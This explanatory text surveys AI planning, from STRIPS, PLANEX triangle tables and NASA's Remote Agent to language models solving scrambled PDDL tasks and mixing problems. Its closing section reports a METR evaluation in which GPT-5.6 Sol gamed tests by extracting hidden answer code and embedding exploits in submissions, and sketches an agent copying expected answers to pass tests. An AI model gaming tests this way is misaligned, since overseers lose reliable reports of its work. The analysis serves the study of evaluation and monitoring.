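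Corrêa also read the reasoning text that the Gemini models produce before their answers. In the blocks world, the model often used the familiar method of putting every block on the table first, which needs no search. A model can therefore solve very large block tasks by carefully applying a known method for hundreds of steps, which is a different achievement from finding a plan in an unfamiliar domain. Sokoban has no such method. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a bad push can be impossible to undo. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

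Earlier models could not manage even careful execution. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 for Miconic, a planning domain in which an elevator delivers passengers to their floors.

#### Did the model recognise the scrambled domains?

Scrambling the names in a task leaves its structure intact, so a model can sometimes still recognise the domain. In its reasoning text, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the blocks world, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite their random names, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It identified Sokoban, for instance, because the task involved a grid and pushing. It may have relied on solutions from its training data for the four domains it identified.

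After scrambling, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained most of its success, scrambling should have hurt it mainly in the domains it didn't recognise, so the equal losses are good evidence that the model can use the operators themselves. However, the grouping depends on what the model wrote, and a model may recognise a domain without mentioning it.

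#### Cost and plan quality

The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated much more reasoning text when the names were scrambled, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 *tokens* (word fragments). Corrêa estimates that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

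Any valid plan counted as a success in this test, regardless of length. According to Corrêa, classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan. A*, for example, can prove that no shorter plan exists, which a language model cannot do.

### Renaming with a smaller model

In a 2026 experiment, Debnath and colleagues found that names had a much larger effect. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an openly available model, on 40 blocks-world tasks whose shortest plans had at most ten actions. They repeated the tasks with a growing share of the predicate and action names replaced by meaningless ones. A program simulated each plan to check whether it worked.

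| Names replaced | Tasks solved (of 40) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

With the names changed, Qwen produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold, but it never declined to answer. The operators and the shortest plans were identical throughout, so the drop must be due to the names, chance, or both. With only 40 tasks, chance could have a considerable effect. The 95% confidence intervals are 52.0% to 79.9% for the original names and 26.3% to 55.4% for the fully renamed tasks.

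Another comparison in the same study doesn't show this effect. On separately generated sets of 40 tasks, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% in the ordinary blocks world and 35% in a renamed version. Because the tasks differed, this is weaker evidence than the experiment above, but it suggests that the result depends a good deal on which tasks are tested.

#### Does the output limit explain the difference?

Debnath and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, while Corrêa set no limit beyond the providers' own. The plans would easily fit within 2,048 tokens, since ten actions take roughly a hundred. But the limit could still have mattered if Qwen needed to reason at length before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 30 times as many tokens on a scrambled task, although those tasks were usually far larger.

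The output limit is probably not the main reason for the decline. If it were, many answers should have stopped before the goal, but Debnath and colleagues attribute the decline to malformed and inapplicable actions. Qwen 2.5-72B is also an older kind of model that lacks GPT-5's extensive training in reasoning. GPT-4.1 had no such output limit in Corrêa's test, yet it fell from 20 tasks to none when the names changed. So the two studies are compatible if weaker models depend heavily on names and stronger ones much less. Debnath and colleagues didn't rerun Qwen with a higher limit, which would settle the question.

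#### Predicting which tasks a language model can solve

In the same study, Debnath and colleagues tested whether a program can tell how difficult a task is without solving it. They used a simplified h_add, which adds up the numbers of the relaxed layers where the goal conditions first appear. The rank correlation between this sum and the shortest plan length averaged 0.931 over three domains, where 1 means that both put the tasks in the same order.

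A neural network built for this purpose reached only 0.400. Qwen reached a surprisingly high 0.826, though on a smaller sample. It was given 20 tasks from other domains, with the length of each one's shortest plan, and asked to rate the difficulty of each new task from 0 to 100.

These correlations cover only tasks that breadth-first search could solve within a small budget. This excludes the hardest tasks, on which h_add might do worse.

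A good estimate of difficulty could help a system send easy tasks to a language model and hard ones to a classical planner. But a measure of the task's structure, such as h_add, can't detect difficulty caused by renaming, which lowered Qwen's success rate by 27.5 percentage points and left h_add unchanged.

Debnath and colleagues therefore also tried setting the threshold with 140 records of what Qwen had actually solved. The best version then solved at least 99 of 100 tasks in each domain. In Logistics, where Qwen solved almost nothing, that version must have sent nearly every task to the planner. Always using the planner solved all 100, and the comparison didn't measure whether involving the language model saved time or money.

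### Letting a language model write the PDDL

Corrêa's tasks came with finished PDDL files. Most people describe what they want in ordinary language, and translating that into PDDL normally takes an expert. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system that does the translation with language models and leaves the planning to a classical planner:

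1. A language model turns the description into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, and then into a PDDL domain and problem.
2. A classical planner, such as Fast Downward, looks for a plan.
3. An *orchestrator*, which is another use of the language model, reads the planner's log and the validator's errors and chooses a specialised prompt to correct the files. One prompt repairs syntax, for example, and another looks for missing constraints. The orchestrator can also write a new prompt for the problem at hand.
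4. The planner tries again, for up to four rounds, and a language model puts the final plan into ordinary language.

They compared this with giving the same description to the language model alone. The table shows success rates in percent on four PlanBench domains, two of which have scrambled or misleading names.

| PlanBench domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
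| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery blocks world | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated deceptive logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The planner helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, but Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the mystery tasks without it. These renamed PlanBench tasks were once the best evidence that language models can't plan, but they are no longer a useful test for a model like Gemini 3 Flash.

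GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are puzzling because the older GPT-5 solved 12 of 45 scrambled block tasks in Corrêa's test, where the tasks were generally far larger. The prompts and reasoning settings may have differed, and the scoring certainly did. La Malfa and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether each plan matched the reference answer. When it graded the same answers three times, the success rate for a single domain varied by up to 12 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain the large gaps in the table, but it makes differences of a few points meaningless.

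#### When the translation makes things worse

On a set of Sokoban puzzles with corridors of 90 to 100 squares, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and only 20% when it had to write PDDL for a planner. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. GPT-5-mini improved from about 13% to 34%. The PDDL version needs facts describing every square and its neighbours, so a model that can solve the puzzle directly may still make a mistake in the files. (La Malfa and colleagues don't establish the cause.)

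The planner also helped little with scheduling. On one set of trip-planning problems, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the planner. La Malfa and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure. If the files contain the wrong rule, even a planner that makes no mistakes will return a wrong itinerary.

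#### Reducing the cost of corrections

Each round of corrections requires a call to the orchestrator, a large language model, to decide what to fix. Mangannavar and colleagues replaced it with a small model that runs on a single graphics processor. The small model chooses among 21 repair routines, and three fixed rules handle the obvious cases, such as stopping once the plan is valid. These decisions cost $0.004 per task, down from $0.18 with GPT-5-mini, and the total number of language-model calls fell by 40 to 50%. The system solved at least as many tasks as it did with GPT-5-mini as the orchestrator, and its success rate came within three percentage points of the version with Gemini 3 Flash.

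The small model was trained on a larger model's recorded choices, taken only from runs that ended with a valid plan. Rewording about 200 of these runs and renaming their objects produced roughly 5,000 training examples.

"Valid" here means that the plan fits the final PDDL files, which the system itself wrote and corrected. One of its routines adds initial facts inferred from the description. If that routine added clear(A) to the three-block task, the impossible circular tower would pass this test and could become a training example. A language model also rates the examples before training and may catch some of these cases, but a person who knows the real task still has to read the files.

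### Prompting a model to use means-ends analysis

Language models can also follow GPS's method directly. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) presents MEDAKA, a prompt for tasks that involve mixing liquids. In the three-block task, the hand never has more than a few actions to choose from, but a robot that pours liquid can pour any amount, so it can't try every action and has to calculate the right one.

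Every pour carries all the liquids in the source along in proportion. If a vessel holds volume $V_j$ with a fraction $c_j$ of some liquid, and the robot adds volume $v$ from a source with fraction $c_i$, the new fraction is

$$c_j' = \frac{V_j c_j + v c_i}{V_j + v}.$$

The prompt tells the model to work through this loop:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and list every difference. If there are none, stop.
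2. Choose a difference and an operator that would reduce it, even if some details are still missing.
3. If a precondition doesn't hold or an amount is unknown, make that a subgoal and solve it, with equations where necessary. Repeat until the action is complete.
4. State the action, write out the new contents of every vessel, and return to step 1.

This is very close to GPS. The main addition is that an unknown quantity counts as an obstacle, just like an unmet precondition. But GPS was a program that enforced its loop, while MEDAKA consists only of instructions and a worked example. The language model produces the whole solution in a single answer, and nothing forces it to follow the steps.

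#### A small mixing problem

Suppose vessel V1 holds 80% liquid P and 20% liquid Q, V2 holds 20% P and 80% Q, and V3 is empty. The goal is 3 litres in V3 with 40% P and 60% Q, that is, 1.2 litres of P and 1.8 litres of Q.

Removing one difference at a time leaves V3 with the wrong volume and the wrong mixture. Pouring 1.5 litres from V1 supplies the required 1.2 litres of P, along with 0.3 litres of Q. V3 then needs another 1.5 litres of Q, which takes 1.875 litres from V2, but this also adds 0.375 litres of P. V3 ends up with 3.375 litres at about 47% P. The household robot system described earlier had the same problem because it also treated each difference separately.

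With MEDAKA's loop, the model would choose "pour from V1 into V3" and find that the amount is unknown. Finding the amount becomes a subgoal. Let $x$ be the volume from V1 and $y$ the volume from V2. The total volume and the amount of P give two equations:

$$x + y = 3, \qquad 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.2.$$

Substituting $y = 3 - x$ into the second equation gives $0.6x = 0.6$, so $x = 1$ and $y = 2$.

The model pours 1 litre from V1 and writes down the new state, in which V3 holds 0.8 litres of P and 0.2 litres of Q. Compared with the goal, V3 is still short 0.4 litres of P and 1.6 litres of Q. Pouring 2 litres from V2 supplies exactly these amounts.

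#### Results on 189 problems

Li and Kingsford tested seven language models on 189 problems of this kind. In 136 of them, the volumes follow from a system of linear equations, as in the example. In the other 53, the liquids must pass through an intermediate vessel whose mixture the model also has to choose, which makes the equations nonlinear. A program simulated each plan and accepted it if the amount of each liquid was within 0.05 litres of the goal.

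The table compares MEDAKA with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with AoT+, a prompt that asks the model to explore possible actions, restate the state from time to time and backtrack when a path looks bad. It gives the percentage of successful attempts, with three attempts per problem.

| Model | Chain of thought | AoT+ | MEDAKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
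| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6 | 71.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 19.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 17.6 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 55.7 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 26.3 | 23.8 | 30.5 |

MEDAKA outperformed the other methods on six of the models and tied with AoT+ on GPT-5.4. The largest gain was on the nonlinear problems, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 33.3% with chain of thought to 87.4% with MEDAKA. The three smaller open models hardly improved on these problems, presumably because they can't do the algebra regardless of the prompt.

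The failed attempts show why exploring and backtracking works poorly on these problems. In one AoT+ answer, the model reached the right volume with the wrong mixture, then added 0.1 litres from one vessel and 0.1 from another, and poured some of the mixture back. It kept adjusting its guess instead of solving the equations. In another failed answer, the model emptied a vessel and later poured from it again. Writing out the contents of every vessel after each action makes this kind of mistake easier to avoid.

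#### How much of the gain comes from means-ends analysis

Li and Kingsford removed parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 91.0% of the problems without the instructions for breaking the goal into subgoals, and 90.5% without the instructions for tracking states and calculating amounts. Gemini 3 Flash solved 75.1% and 76.0%, respectively.

Both parts help, but either one alone provides most of the benefit for Claude. Careful bookkeeping and algebra raised its score from 77.8% to 91.0% without means-ends analysis, and adding that analysis raised it another 3.5 percentage points. The subgoals mattered more for Gemini 3 Flash, which gained 9.5 points without them and a further 6.9 with them. The study's title is accurate, but much of the improvement comes from making the model write down every state and solve the equations.

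MEDAKA's answers are also longer. Counting the prompt, it used between 1.8 and 3.8 times as many tokens as chain of thought. On GPT-5.4 it used more than twice as many as AoT+ for the same score. To check whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain, Li and Kingsford gave chain of thought three attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 86.8% this way, compared with 94.5% using MEDAKA with one attempt. MEDAKA also scored higher on three other models, but not on GPT-5.4 or the two Gemma models.

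The three-attempt figure also indicates what a simple LLM-Modulo system could achieve with a perfect checker and no feedback. If Claude's chance of success had been an independent 77.8% on every attempt, three attempts would have solved about 99% of the problems. It solved far fewer because it failed some problems every time. A checker can reject those wrong answers, but the system can't return a plan until the model proposes a correct one.

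In practice, a conventional solver would be a better choice for the 136 linear problems, and Li and Kingsford used one to make sure that those problems had solutions. They excluded such tools from the comparison to measure what the language models could do alone.

They also switched off the models' *thinking mode*, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, to keep it from interfering with the methods under test. This makes the comparison between prompts cleaner, but people often use these models with thinking mode on. A model that already tracks states and sets up equations in its own reasoning may gain much less from MEDAKA, and the study doesn't measure this.

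## Noticing that a plan has gone wrong and choosing the correction

MEDAKA's prompt makes a language model write out the contents of every vessel after each pour, but the model calculates those contents rather than measuring them. If a real robot spilled a tenth of a litre, the written state would be wrong from then on, and later amounts could be wrong too. Plans from STRIPS, FF and LAMA have the same weakness because planners work from a description of the world, which can become inaccurate as soon as the robot starts to move.

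*Execution monitoring* means comparing what an agent observes during execution with what its plan requires. An agent that does this runs a loop:

1. Predict the state that the next action should produce, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = \gamma(s_t, a_t)$.
2. Carry out the action and observe the real state, or as much of it as the sensors show.
3. Compare the two and decide whether any difference matters for the rest of the plan.
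4. If it does, choose a correction. Otherwise, go on to the next action.

*Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) describes agents that can run checks before and after an action. In one example, a traveller's handheld device plans to buy a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver over the internet. The device has no information on whether it will have a connection or whether airlines sell tickets to Denver online, so it adds sensing actions to the plan and buys the ticket only if the results allow it. After an action, such an agent can also check for some of the action's expected effects. These checks can miss a failure that affects only a later part of the plan.

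### A slip that the next action doesn't reveal

Suppose the robot hand has carried out the first four actions of the six-action plan. C is on the table and B is on C. While the hand moves towards A, B slides off C and lands upright on the table.

A monitor that checks only the next action's preconditions detects no error. Picking up A requires the hand to be empty and A to be clear and on the table, all of which are true. Stacking A on B then requires only that the hand is holding A and that B is clear, which are also true. Both actions have their intended effects. The robot finishes with A on B as planned, but B is on the table instead of on C, so the goal is not met.

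A monitor that checks everything the rest of the plan needs also checks for on(B, C), because the goal requires it and neither remaining action supplies it. It catches the slip before the hand touches A. The robot can then pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B, which takes four actions. If the robot notices the slip only when it checks the goal at the end, it has wasted two actions and needs six more, because it first has to take A off B and put it down. That makes eight actions after the slip instead of four.

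Comparing the whole predicted state with the observed one would also catch the slip, but it would raise false alarms. If someone slid a fourth block under C, ontable(C) would become false, although neither the remaining actions nor the goal depends on that fact. In a busy room, a robot that stopped for every such difference would often stop unnecessarily.

### Triangle tables

PLANEX, the program that carried out STRIPS plans on the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey, checks what the rest of the plan needs. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how to work this out for a plan $a_1; \dots; a_n$. The program starts from the goal $G$ and goes backwards:

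$$K_{n+1} = G, \qquad K_i = \mathrm{pre}(a_i) \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus \mathrm{add}(a_i)).$$

The set $K_i$ is called a *kernel*. If every fact in $K_i$ is true and the actions work as described, the plan from action $i$ onwards will reach the goal.

For the three blocks, $K_7$ is the goal, on(A, B) and on(B, C). Going back over stack(A, B) gives $K_6$, which consists of holding(A), clear(B) and on(B, C). Going back over pick-up(A) gives $K_5$, which consists of clear(A), ontable(A), handempty, clear(B) and on(B, C). The slip makes on(B, C) false. $K_1$ is exactly the six facts of the initial state.

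In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) store this information in a *triangle table*. The version below leaves out facts that no later action or goal condition uses. A fact's column shows which action supplied it, and its row shows which action needs it.

| Needed by | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. unstack C from A | on(C, A), clear(C), handempty | | | | | | |
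| 2. put down C | | holding(C) | | | | | |
| 3. pick up B | clear(B), ontable(B) | | handempty | | | | |
| 4. stack B on C | | | clear(C) | holding(B) | | | |
| 5. pick up A | ontable(A) | clear(A) | | | handempty | | |
| 6. stack A on B | | | | | clear(B) | holding(A) | |
| 7. goal | | | | | on(B, C) | | on(A, B) |

Each entry is a causal link of the kind that partial-order planners record. Kernel 5 is the rectangle covering rows 5 to 7 and the columns from "Start" to 4. It contains everything that the start and the first four actions have supplied and that something later still needs.

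PLANEX looks for the highest-numbered kernel that is true and carries out the action that follows it. After the slip, on(B, C) is false, so kernels 5, 6 and 7 fail. Kernel 4 requires the hand to be holding B, so it fails as well. Kernel 3 requires all three blocks to be clear, A and B to be on the table, and the hand to be empty. All of that is true, so PLANEX goes back to action 3 and finishes the tower in four actions without calling the planner.

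The order of the tests matters because PLANEX runs a slow theorem prover for each one. PLANEX scans the table roughly from the bottom row up and from left to right, and never tests an entry twice. In this case it finds kernel 3 after testing eight facts. Fikes and colleagues conjectured that no other scan needs fewer tests on average, but had no proof.

Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, proposed turning the tables into a general programming language for robots. The backwards calculation, or regression, is still in use. According to a recent blog post that borrows the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, regression and the paper's way of generalising plans made possible a learning method that beat the best existing planners. This is the author's own claim, in a post advertising the work.

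### What PLANEX could and couldn't correct

Fikes illustrates PLANEX with a longer task in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. The account describes what the system was expected to do, so it isn't evidence from a real run. On the robot's map, one box is in the wrong place, another is missing, and a closed door is marked as open.

| What the robot finds | What PLANEX does |
| --- | --- |
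| On its way to the first box, it bumps into a box that isn't on the map | The robot adds the box to the map, and PLANEX repeats the action, which now takes a different route |
| The first box isn't where the map shows it, but is already next to the second | PLANEX skips the action of pushing them together |
| The door to the third box is closed | No kernel is true, so PLANEX calls STRIPS |

When PLANEX calls STRIPS, it passes every kernel as a possible goal, so the new plan only has to get the robot back to some point in the old one. Here STRIPS finds a five-action detour through another room, after which only the last action of the original plan remains.

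PLANEX works with a general form of the plan, in which some objects are left unspecified. If the robot was supposed to push a box under a window and another box is already there, PLANEX can accept that box instead. If a door is locked, PLANEX may be able to repeat part of the plan with a different door and room.

PLANEX starts from the end of the plan, so it can correct some of the planner's mistakes. Fikes and colleagues mention plans that contain an action followed by one that undoes it. STRIPS's ten-action plan for the three-block task has such a detour, in which the hand stacks A on B and then takes it off. After the first two actions, all the blocks are on the table and the hand is empty. The kernel before action 7, which picks up B, is then already true, so PLANEX skips actions 3 to 6. It skips two such detours in the fourteen-action plan. In both cases the robot carries out the six-action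 plan, and to find out why, an auditor has to look at the executor's tests as well as the planner's trace.

PLANEX tests the facts in the robot's model, so it misses a slip that no sensor detects. It can skip or repeat parts of the old plan, but it can't find a better plan that uses other actions. If a door opens and creates a shortcut, the kernels for the longer route are still true, so the robot stays on that route. The published algorithm also doesn't count attempts. If B slid off C every time, kernel 3 would be true after each slip, and the robot would restack B forever.

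Replanning after every action would avoid several of these problems, but Fikes and colleagues rejected it because it would take too much computing time. In their experiments, STRIPS took between two and twelve minutes to find plans of only four to seven actions when it couldn't reuse stored ones. Costinescu and Burschka's household system found its pouring plan in 0.034 seconds, and at that speed constant replanning looks much more reasonable.

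### How often to reconsider

Planning takes time, and an agent that keeps thinking may miss its chance to act. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this tradeoff in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, and a *cautious* one reconsiders after every step.

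When the grid changed slowly, the bold agents scored more, because plans usually stayed valid and the cautious agents wasted time rechecking theirs. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better, because the bold agents often walked to holes that had already disappeared.

A simple model shows the same tradeoff. Suppose a check takes as long as $c$ actions, the agent checks after every $k$ actions, and each action has a small chance $q$ of coinciding with a change that ruins the plan. Everything the agent does between the change and the next check is wasted, which is $(k-1)/2$ actions on average. The expected loss per action is then about

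$$L(k) = \frac{c}{k} + \frac{q(k-1)}{2}, \quad \text{which is smallest at} \quad k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{q}}.$$

If a check takes as long as one action and 1 action in 50 brings a change that ruins the plan, the agent should check after every 10 actions. It then loses 0.19 actions' worth of time per action to checks and wasted work, compared with 1 if it checks after every action. If only 1 action in 200 brings such a change, it should check after every 20. This calculation assumes that discovering the change late only wastes actions. A robot that might drop something fragile or drive off a ledge should check more often.

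Testing a kernel usually takes much less computation than planning, so an agent can test after every action and call the planner only when a test fails. This avoids most of the cautious agent's computation, but the agent still misses new opportunities. In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, the agent itself decides whether to act or think further, and how many actions of an unfinished plan to commit to. Making these choices carefully reduced the total time to reach the goal in several benchmark domains.

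### Choosing a response

An agent that has found a mismatch has several options:

| Response | Three-block example | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | Someone slides a fourth block under C | The rest of the plan doesn't depend on the change |
| Retry | The hand closes beside A and misses it | The preconditions still hold and the failure was probably bad luck |
| Repair | The hand has stacked A on B before the robot notices that B has slipped | A few extra actions lead back to the old plan |
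| Replan | Someone has built a different tower | Little of the old plan is still useful, or planning is cheap |
| Diagnose | B slides off C three times in a row | The same correction keeps failing |
| Change the goal | B has broken in two | The goal is out of reach, or something more urgent has come up |

Retrying is a good first response when failures are random, but each further failure makes a lasting cause more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that C is too slippery to hold B at all, and that B otherwise slips one time in ten. After one slip, the probability that C is too slippery is

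$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 53\%.$$

After two slips it is 92%, and after three it is 99%. With these numbers, a second retry is hard to justify, and the robot should find out what is wrong with C. In Fikes's scenario, repeating the first action made sense because the collision had added a new box to the map, so the second attempt took a different route.

#### Repairing the old plan or making a new one

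Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that repairing a plan is no easier than making a new one in the worst case, even though most of the work seems to be done already. In their version of the problem, a program receives a new task, a plan for an old task and a number $k$, and has to decide whether the new task has a plan that keeps at least $k$ actions from the old plan.

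In general this problem is PSPACE-complete, just like planning from scratch. It can't be easier, because with an empty old plan and $k = 0$ it is an ordinary planning task. But Nebel and Koehler proved that it can be harder for some tasks. In one class, a program can quickly decide whether a plan exists, but deciding how much of an old plan it can keep is NP-complete, at least if the old actions must stay in order. This is true even when the old and new tasks start from the same state and their goals differ in a single condition.

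The extra difficulty comes from having to keep as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler therefore recommend this kind of repair only when keeping the old actions is important in itself. Otherwise, a planner can reuse whatever parts of the old plan fit.

There are good reasons to keep a plan stable once execution has begun. If a robot with twenty deliveries to make finds one corridor blocked, a fresh plan might be slightly shorter but reorder all the deliveries, so that everyone waiting needs a new time. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared replanning with a repair method based on LPG, a planner that makes local changes to a flawed plan. The repaired plans stayed closer to the originals, and the method could also produce them more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) still cites this result as a reason to repair plans when outside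 events or other agents disrupt them, for example in warehouses.

These findings are consistent with Nebel and Koehler's proofs, which concern the hardest cases and repairs that keep as much of the old plan as possible. The repair method that Fox and colleagues tested doesn't guarantee that much reuse. Much later, *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* introduced the first method that guarantees the closest possible plan to the old one. It translates the old plan and the new task into an ordinary planning problem.

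Repair and replanning give the same four actions after the slip, or the same six if the robot notices late, so the three-block task gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Diagnosis on a spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA put a program called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a probe already far from Earth. One part of the program made plans, and another, the executive, carried them out. A third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults using a model of how each of the spacecraft's components behaves when it works and when it fails. If the sensor readings didn't fit the commands the executive had sent, Livingstone searched for the most likely set of failures that would explain the readings. It could then look for commands that would restore whatever the plan needed.

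The engineers couldn't count on real faults occurring during the test, so they simulated four:

| Simulated fault | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The camera's power switch was stuck on | Tried the switch again, then made a new plan in which the camera stayed on |
| An electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| A sensor gave false readings | Recognised that the sensor was unreliable and ignored it |
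| A thruster was stuck off | Switched to a way of steering that didn't need the thruster |

Without diagnosis, an agent would have trusted the false sensor readings and tried to correct a problem that didn't exist.

A real, unplanned fault also occurred on the second day, when Remote Agent failed to turn off the probe's ion engine. Two processes in the executive were waiting for each other because the code lacked a lock to keep their steps from overlapping. People on the ground noticed and stopped the run. The team completed the remaining tests in a shorter run three days later.

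Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the program itself, so it could not diagnose a deadlock in the executive. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found an error of the same kind in another part of the executive by analysing a model of its code. An agent therefore needs an outside check on its monitoring, even if only a timer that raises an alarm when nothing has happened for too long.

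### Changing the goal

Retrying, repairing and replanning all keep the original goal. In *goal-driven autonomy*, an approach that researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and elsewhere developed from around 2010, the agent can reconsider that goal. It detects that its observations differ from what it expected, looks for an explanation, forms a new goal if the explanation warrants one, and decides which of its goals to pursue now.

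If a delivery robot finds water in a corridor, for example, a replanner would look for a dry route. A goal-driven agent might conclude that a pipe has burst and adopt the goal of telling the building's staff, before or after its delivery. The second response is more useful, but someone has to supply the knowledge that links water to burst pipes and burst pipes to a new goal. Someone also has to decide which goals the agent may drop, because otherwise it could abandon the one its user cares about.

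The agents that Kakas and colleagues describe can change their top-level goals in two separate ways. They can revise the goals they have chosen for themselves, and they can add goals in reaction to events, such as a message from another agent. A set of preferences determines whether an agent should next plan, sense, act or revise its goals, depending on the situation.

Changing the goal doesn't help if the plan stays the same. In the simulation framework by Gnatyshak and colleagues, agents can revise their goals at every step, but they call the planner only when the current plan has failed or finished. An agent could therefore adopt a new goal and still carry out the rest of the plan for the old one. To prevent this, a programmer would have to treat a change of goal as a plan failure.

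### Recovery in language-model agents

A language-model agent runs a similar loop when it uses tools. The model issues a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the model reads the output or error message before choosing the next command.

Recovery matters more in longer tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Without any corrections, its chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. A benchmark that reports only whether the whole task succeeded doesn't show whether an agent recovers well or rarely makes mistakes.

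Some experiments with language models as planners suggest how well different corrections work, although they tested written plans, not failures during execution. On Li and Kingsford's mixing problems, simple retrying gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 limited help because some failures, as with the slippery block, had a lasting cause.

Specific error messages give the model new information. The success of Mangannavar and colleagues' small repair model suggests that choosing a correction may not require a very capable model if a separate program detects the errors. An agent that works on a computer doesn't always have such a program and may have to judge for itself whether a step has worked.

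### When a correction closes only the measured gap

Every loop of this kind reduces the *measured* difference between the current state and the goal. If someone puts a lamp next to a thermostat's sensor, the reading rises and the heater stays off while the room remains cold. A thermostat can't move a lamp, but an agent with many possible actions may be able to change the measurement without doing the task.

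A classical planner can meet its goal in an unintended way only if the operators allow it. Suppose the goal says that a program passes its tests, and the operators include both repairing the program and copying the expected answers from a file. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will copy the answers if that takes fewer actions. Its plan is valid, and the mistake is in the goal. Nobody writes out a list of operators for a language-model agent that can run any command on a computer, so nobody can check one for such shortcuts beforehand.

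METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

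METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the result depends heavily on how those attempts count:

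| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the scoring program. Counting it as failure gives an estimate closer to what a user would want to know, but it may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It could also overestimate the model, because any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success.

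Discarding the attempts sounds like a fair compromise, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that tell METR the most, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

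These results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol has a general aim of getting high scores. METR defines cheating by what a model does, whatever its reasons, and notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

One remedy is to monitor more than the final score, just as a kernel includes on(B, C) even though the next action doesn't need it. A test could require both that the program passes and that the agent never opened the files containing the answers. But this covers only the shortcuts someone has thought of.

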